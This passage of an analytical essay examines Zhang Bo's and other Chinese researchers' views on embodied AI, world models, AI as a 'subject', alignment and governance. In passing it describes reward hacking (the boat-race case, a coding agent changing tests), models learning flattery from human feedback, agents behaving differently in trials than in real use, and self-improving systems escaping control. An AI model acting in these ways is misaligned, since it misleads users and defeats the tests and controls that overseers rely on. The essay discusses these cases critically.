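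Using a checker during training can make the combination closer, because the rules then help shape the network itself instead of only filtering its output. Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu, gave an example at the January 2026 summit, according to ChinaTalk's translation. Users had asked the company's GLM-4.5 model to write a playable version of Plants vs. Zombies, and the result was full of bugs. Zhipu collected many programming environments in which a computer could verify the model's work, and used them for reinforcement learning.

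Whitfield Diffie, one of the inventors of public-key cryptography, wants to extend checking well beyond mathematics. In 智东西's *智源大会连甩1个大脑3个大模型4个智能体，图灵奖得主：2050机器智能将主宰世界* (2026), he argues that developers should first write a formal specification of what a program must do, then write the program, and finally prove that it meets the specification. He expects AI to do much of the proving. This could make software far more reliable, but somebody still has to write the specification correctly. For most of what people ask a chatbot, nobody knows how to write one.

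### From saying to doing

Zhang said in 2023 that ChatGPT was not AGI because it had succeeded only in language. In October 2024 he presented embodied AI as a bridge between the digital and physical worlds. The evidence for this statement is thin, because the two pages that report it amount to one source. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' notice repeats the text that accompanied a video from the state broadcaster CGTN, with a script by Du (2024). Neither page gives his reasons in detail, but the 2020 article suggests one, since it argued that a machine would have to learn ideas such as eating and sleeping by acting in an environment.

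In September 2026 he told the students that action had to be added to language models, which could only talk.

The complaint was out of date for work on a computer. Li Guangmi, who moderated the panel at the January summit, said that AI agents could already reason in the background for three to five hours and do one to two days' worth of human work. According to ChinaTalk's summary of a talk by Yang Zhilin, the founder of Moonshot AI, the company's Kimi K2 model could carry out two to three hundred steps of tool use, in which a model calls on other programs. These figures don't measure how good the work was, but a system that works this way does more than talk.

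Zhang probably would not dispute this. In January 2026, when he sorted AI into levels of "subject", he said it had already reached the level of action. He made the September remark while discussing robots, so he very likely meant physical action, and work that ends in a computer file is no evidence about that. Lin Junyang, who led the technical work on Alibaba's Qwen models, made the same distinction at the January summit. Lin said that agents worked mostly in computer environments, and that even with a scientific success like AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, people still had to run physical experiments before it could transform drug development.

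Zhang named two routes to physical action. One joins language, vision and action. The other first builds a world model from video, then adds language and action. A world model predicts what will happen next, including what will follow from something the robot does:

s(t+1) = f(s(t), a(t))

Here s(t) is the state of the world at time t and a(t) is the action. On the first route, a robot in the rowing boat would use a network to turn the camera picture and the instruction "row to the bank" into a movement of the oars. On the second, the robot could also predict where the boat would be after each possible stroke and choose the stroke that brings it closest to the bank.

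In 智东西's *70分钟深度对话黄铁军* (2026), Huang Tiejun calls vision-language-action systems three models stitched together, but thinks they are quite adequate for companies with a well-defined job such as moving or gripping objects. For a robot that can cope anywhere, Huang prefers a world model that handles perception, thinking and the prediction of action in one network. This design is more unified than Zhang's second route, which adds language and action afterwards.

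Some people in the industry doubt that robots need a separate approach. In *对话智谱、银河通用、光轮、滴普*, the technology outlet 甲子光年 (2026) introduces an October 2026 panel discussion with the view that language models are swallowing everything and that physical AI is merely a subset of them. The idea has some basis, since a network can predict actions as tokens in much the same way as words. But a robot has to deal with weight, friction and things that break, so its mistakes can matter more than a chatbot's wrong word.

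Progress on robots is harder to judge than progress on computer work. 每日经济新闻's *“AI春晚”智源大会主角更替继续，AI狂潮寻找下一站* (June 2026) described world models as still at an early stage. Huang expected robots to reach human level in everyday work within two or three years, provided researchers could fix their poor grasp of physical common sense and heavy energy use. Zhang gave the students no date. He warned them that investors' money was likely to produce a bubble, and told them not to build only robots that turn somersaults for an audience. At BAAI's 2025 conference, robots had fought and danced on the main stage.

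## Whether models should be aligned with humans, and who should be governed

### Governing the output

In July 2023 Zhang named the governance of generative AI as one of three developments that nobody could stop, along with changes in AI research and in industry. Xu reports that he linked governance to ChatGPT's faults, which meant that its output might not meet requirements. So in 2023 he was talking about governing what the machine produced. He wanted third-generation AI to be controllable, and he insisted that machine learning must give correct results, because only then could it support new applications and the growth of industry.

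Neither Xu's report nor the Chinese Academy of Sciences' notice of October 2024, which is about embodied AI, has Zhang calling for models to be aligned with human values. Both are short press items, and he gave other talks in those years, so he may have made such a call elsewhere. Minlie Huang, who works at the institute where Zhang is honorary director, did make one. In *The super alignment of large language models*, the abstract of a 2024 talk, Huang says it is becoming "more and more crucial" to make sure that models are "really aligned and safe for our societies".

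### The talk of January 2026

Zhang gave the closing talk at the AGI-Next summit on 10 January 2026. In ChinaTalk's translation, he began by saying that AI used to be just a tool. People now want it to take on harder and harder tasks, but they also fear that it will surpass them and become a new "subject", something that acts in its own right. He said that humanity had been the only subject until now, and that even this was difficult to manage because humanity is many subjects with different demands.

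He then described three levels of subject. A functional subject acts, and he said AI had already reached this level and that people welcomed it because it was useful. A normative subject can also bear responsibility for its actions. Machines have not reached this level. Zhang hopes they will, but thinks the technical problems are very hard. An experiential subject is conscious, which he said people feared most. He told people who run companies that they could concentrate on action and responsibility and perhaps leave consciousness for later.

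If a software agent deletes a customer's records by mistake, the customer will pursue the company that built or ran the agent, because the agent has no money to pay compensation and punishment would mean nothing to it. The translation doesn't cover what a machine would need before it could be held responsible.

The levels also don't follow one another as strictly as their numbering suggests. A dog is presumably conscious, but nobody holds it to a contract, and a company can owe damages without being conscious. Machines might therefore become conscious before anyone works out how to make them responsible, in which case Zhang's advice would leave companies unprepared.

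Tang Jie of Zhipu was more relaxed about this at the same summit. Tang thought machine self-awareness was possible and worth exploring, and that AI might one day be conscious. Tang described a modest starting point, a model that can explain why it produced something and what its goals are. Such a model would be easier to hold to account, so this work may help with responsibility well before it bears on consciousness.

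Some Chinese writers reject calling AI a subject of any kind. Yang Jianlei (2026), in *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么*, an essay from the Communist Party journal Red Flag Manuscript, argues that AI should be seen as a tool of production, not a "quasi-subject", because it has no independent consciousness, value judgement or moral responsibility. Yang and Zhang disagree less than this suggests. Both think that today's AI bears no responsibility, and Yang also writes that machines have gone from passive tools to agents that perceive, decide and actively collaborate, which is roughly what Zhang means by a functional subject.

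Zhang then said that companies had to consider alignment and governance. He asked whether machines must align with humans at all. Humans have virtues, he said, but they are also greedy and deceptive, and machines "originally had none of these traits". He added that humans are clearly not the highest standard. On governance, he thought it was more important to govern people, meaning researchers and users, than to govern machines.

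He spent the rest of the talk on entrepreneurs. Before large language models he had strongly opposed his students starting businesses, but now he thought the best students should. He said entrepreneurs would have six kinds of responsibility and described one, which was to turn knowledge, ethics and applications into reusable tools so that AI becomes as widely available as water or electricity. He said they should also take responsibility for governance, but in the translation he mentions no law, regulator or penalty. Leaving these out suited an event that an AI company co-hosted, but founders who are short of money have good reasons to neglect a duty that nobody enforces.

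### Aligned with what?

Zhang's argument assumes that machines did not originally have human vices. This is true of a chess program but doubtful for a language model, whose training text includes people's lies, boasts and swindles. Such a model can imitate deceit before anyone has tried to align it. Tang Shiqi, dean of international studies at Peking University, makes this point in *作答人工智能发展的时代之问* (2026), calling AI a mirror of human intelligence and arguing that the deception, hatred and war among people inevitably carry over into it. If so, leaving a model unaligned would not keep it free of these vices. Much of what developers call alignment is an attempt to train such conduct out.

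"Aligning with humans" can mean different things. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel distinguishes AI that follows a person's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests or values. Zhang's objection is much stronger against some of these kinds of alignment than others. Suppose a woman asks an AI agent to sell her used car, which has a failing gearbox.

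An agent that copies human conduct may keep quiet about a fault in something being sold, because it has learned from many advertisements in which the seller did the same. Zhang is right about this agent, and nobody should want a machine that treats people's average behaviour as its standard.

An agent that follows its user's intentions mentions the gearbox if the woman is honest, but helps her cheat the buyer if that is what she wants. Zhang's objection applies to this agent only when the user is greedy or deceptive. Users are like this often enough to matter, which is one reason developers train models to refuse some requests.

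The agent could instead follow values that people would endorse on reflection. Gabriel discusses one way of finding them, John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", in which people choose rules without knowing their position in society. Someone who didn't know whether they would be the buyer or the seller would probably want sellers to disclose faults. That humans are greedy and deceptive is a weak objection to this kind of alignment. People already condemn greed and deceit, and Zhang relied on that human standard when he said that humans fell short.

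Zhang's remark that humanity is many subjects with different demands is a better objection. Buyers and sellers might agree about gearboxes, but people disagree deeply about religion, family and free speech. Gabriel answers that the task is to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs can all endorse, without first settling which morality is true. That may not be enough, because whole societies have defended slavery, and some of the defenders had thought about it carefully. This supports a weaker version of Zhang's point, that human values should stay open to correction. But developers would still need another standard to align a machine with, and Zhang names none in the translation of his talk.

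Human feedback fits none of these descriptions neatly. The reward model usually learns scores r from people's choices between two answers, A and B:

P(people choose A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If people choose a flattering answer over a frank one three times out of four, the reward model will learn to score the flattering answer higher by ln 3, or about 1.1. Training then pushes the language model towards flattery, even if the same people would say, when asked, they disapprove of it. Zhang's objection is a good argument against this method, but it supports collecting better judgements from people more than it supports giving up on alignment.

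Zhang could not give up alignment entirely without abandoning the controllability he asked for in 2023. A controllable system is one whose output meets people's requirements, which is very close to alignment with their intentions. He did not withdraw that demand in the January talk. If he had called for alignment with human *values* in some other talk, his January remarks would qualify that call but not reverse it, because he presented alignment as a question worth discussing and did not say it was wrong.

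### People or systems

A fraud in Hong Kong shows why Zhang might put governing people first. In early 2024 criminals used AI to create fake images of a company's executives and persuaded a finance employee to transfer about HK$200 million. The case appears in Yicai (2026), *AI狂飙，如何踩住“刹车”？*, a report on an interview with Xue Lan, dean of Schwarzman College at Tsinghua. As far as anyone knows, the problem was the criminals using the software, which did what they wanted. Xue said the government already required watermarks and labels on AI-generated content, but that such technical measures were far from enough.

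People also respond to penalties in a way that software doesn't. A court can fine a company or imprison a fraudster. And people decide whether to train a model, release it or connect it to a bank account, so rules about those decisions can work even when nobody understands how the model works. This fits with Zhang's complaint in 2023 that nobody could explain where ChatGPT's abilities came from.

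The case for controlling systems is that they can behave badly even when nobody wants them to. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described a harmless case in *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016). OpenAI had trained a program to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points, assuming it would learn to race. Instead, it circled in a lagoon and hit the same targets repeatedly, because that scored more than finishing the course. Similarly, a coding agent rewarded for passing automatic tests could change the tests, since that may be easier than fixing the program. A law against dishonest users would not prevent this, because the agent can cheat without the user doing anything wrong.

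The boat race also partly supports Zhang's view. People chose the reward, and a better choice might have prevented the problem, so governing developers could reduce this kind of misconduct, provided somebody tests the systems.

A test covers only the situations that somebody thought to include. The image classifier that took the Alps for a dog would have passed a test on the original photograph. Similarly, an agent that was honest in a hundred trial sales might still cheat in a real sale that differed from them. A regulator would also struggle to hold a developer responsible for carelessness about a danger that nobody can measure well.

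Xue's main worry was a system that improves itself. He warned that once it passed some threshold, the danger could no longer be controlled, and he suggested technical red lines similar to the international safety rules for nuclear non-proliferation. Penalties for the developers would come too late by then. Zeng Yi, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, told the World Peace Forum in July 2026 that "our responsibility" was to control AI, according to 观察者网 (2026), in *“AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在”*. Zeng's wording avoids the choice Zhang set up, because it makes people answerable for keeping control of the systems. Zhang's ranking is sensible for deciding who should answer for harm, but much less convincing as a guide to where the technical work should go.

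### Development first

In September 2026 a student at Zhang Bo's old school asked him how to balance governance and innovation. The reporter Zhang Liqing quotes him as answering that China must put development first, because the future world would be hard to govern if China did not master AI, and only mastery would make the governance of AI possible. The reporter's subheading also calls governance the "safety bottom line", but that phrase is not in the quoted answer.

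Zhang's answer goes further than the usual description of Chinese policy. Zhou Li (2026) writes in *从技术变革到全球治理* that China gives development and governance equal weight, while the European Union has chosen to regulate first.

Europe is also the obvious example for Zhang's side. By Zhou's figures, only 13% of EU companies use AI, far fewer than in China or the United States, and Europe has to buy 60% of its AI chips from Nvidia. A country that depends on foreign systems may have little say over how they work. If it has strong models of its own, its researchers can study how they fail, and its officials have something to bargain with. In the interview with Xue, Yicai's editor-in-chief, Yang Yudong, raised a related fear that a few countries and giant companies would end up with both the technology and the power to decide how others use it. Delay also deprives people of whatever good the technology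 would have done.

It is harder to show that regulation caused Europe's weakness. Zhou also blames expensive electricity and slow grid connections for holding back AI projects, citing OpenAI's decision in April 2026 to pause a large computing project in north-east England. Britain is outside the EU and its AI law. The EU also passed a comprehensive AI law in 2024 without leading the technology, which contradicts the claim that AI can be governed only after it has been mastered. Zhang may have a point about enforcement, since it is unclear whether the EU can check that foreign companies obey the law.

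The case for putting safety first depends on whether mistakes can be undone. Xue said that people fully understand the consequences of nuclear weapons, whereas much about AI is unknown. If a self-improving system could escape control, a country that developed AI before governing it might lose the chance to govern it. A country could also build a powerful model without mastering it, as Zhang's own complaint about ChatGPT's unexplained abilities suggests.

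Another problem with Zhang's argument is that any government can use it. If American officials also believe that only their country's mastery will make AI governable, neither side has a reason to slow down, and both may take risks they would prefer to avoid. An agreement could change this, but each side would need a way to check that the other was keeping it. Xue was fairly hopeful, because China and the United States had agreed to hold talks on AI during President Trump's visit to China. They had yet to turn that agreement into a working mechanism.
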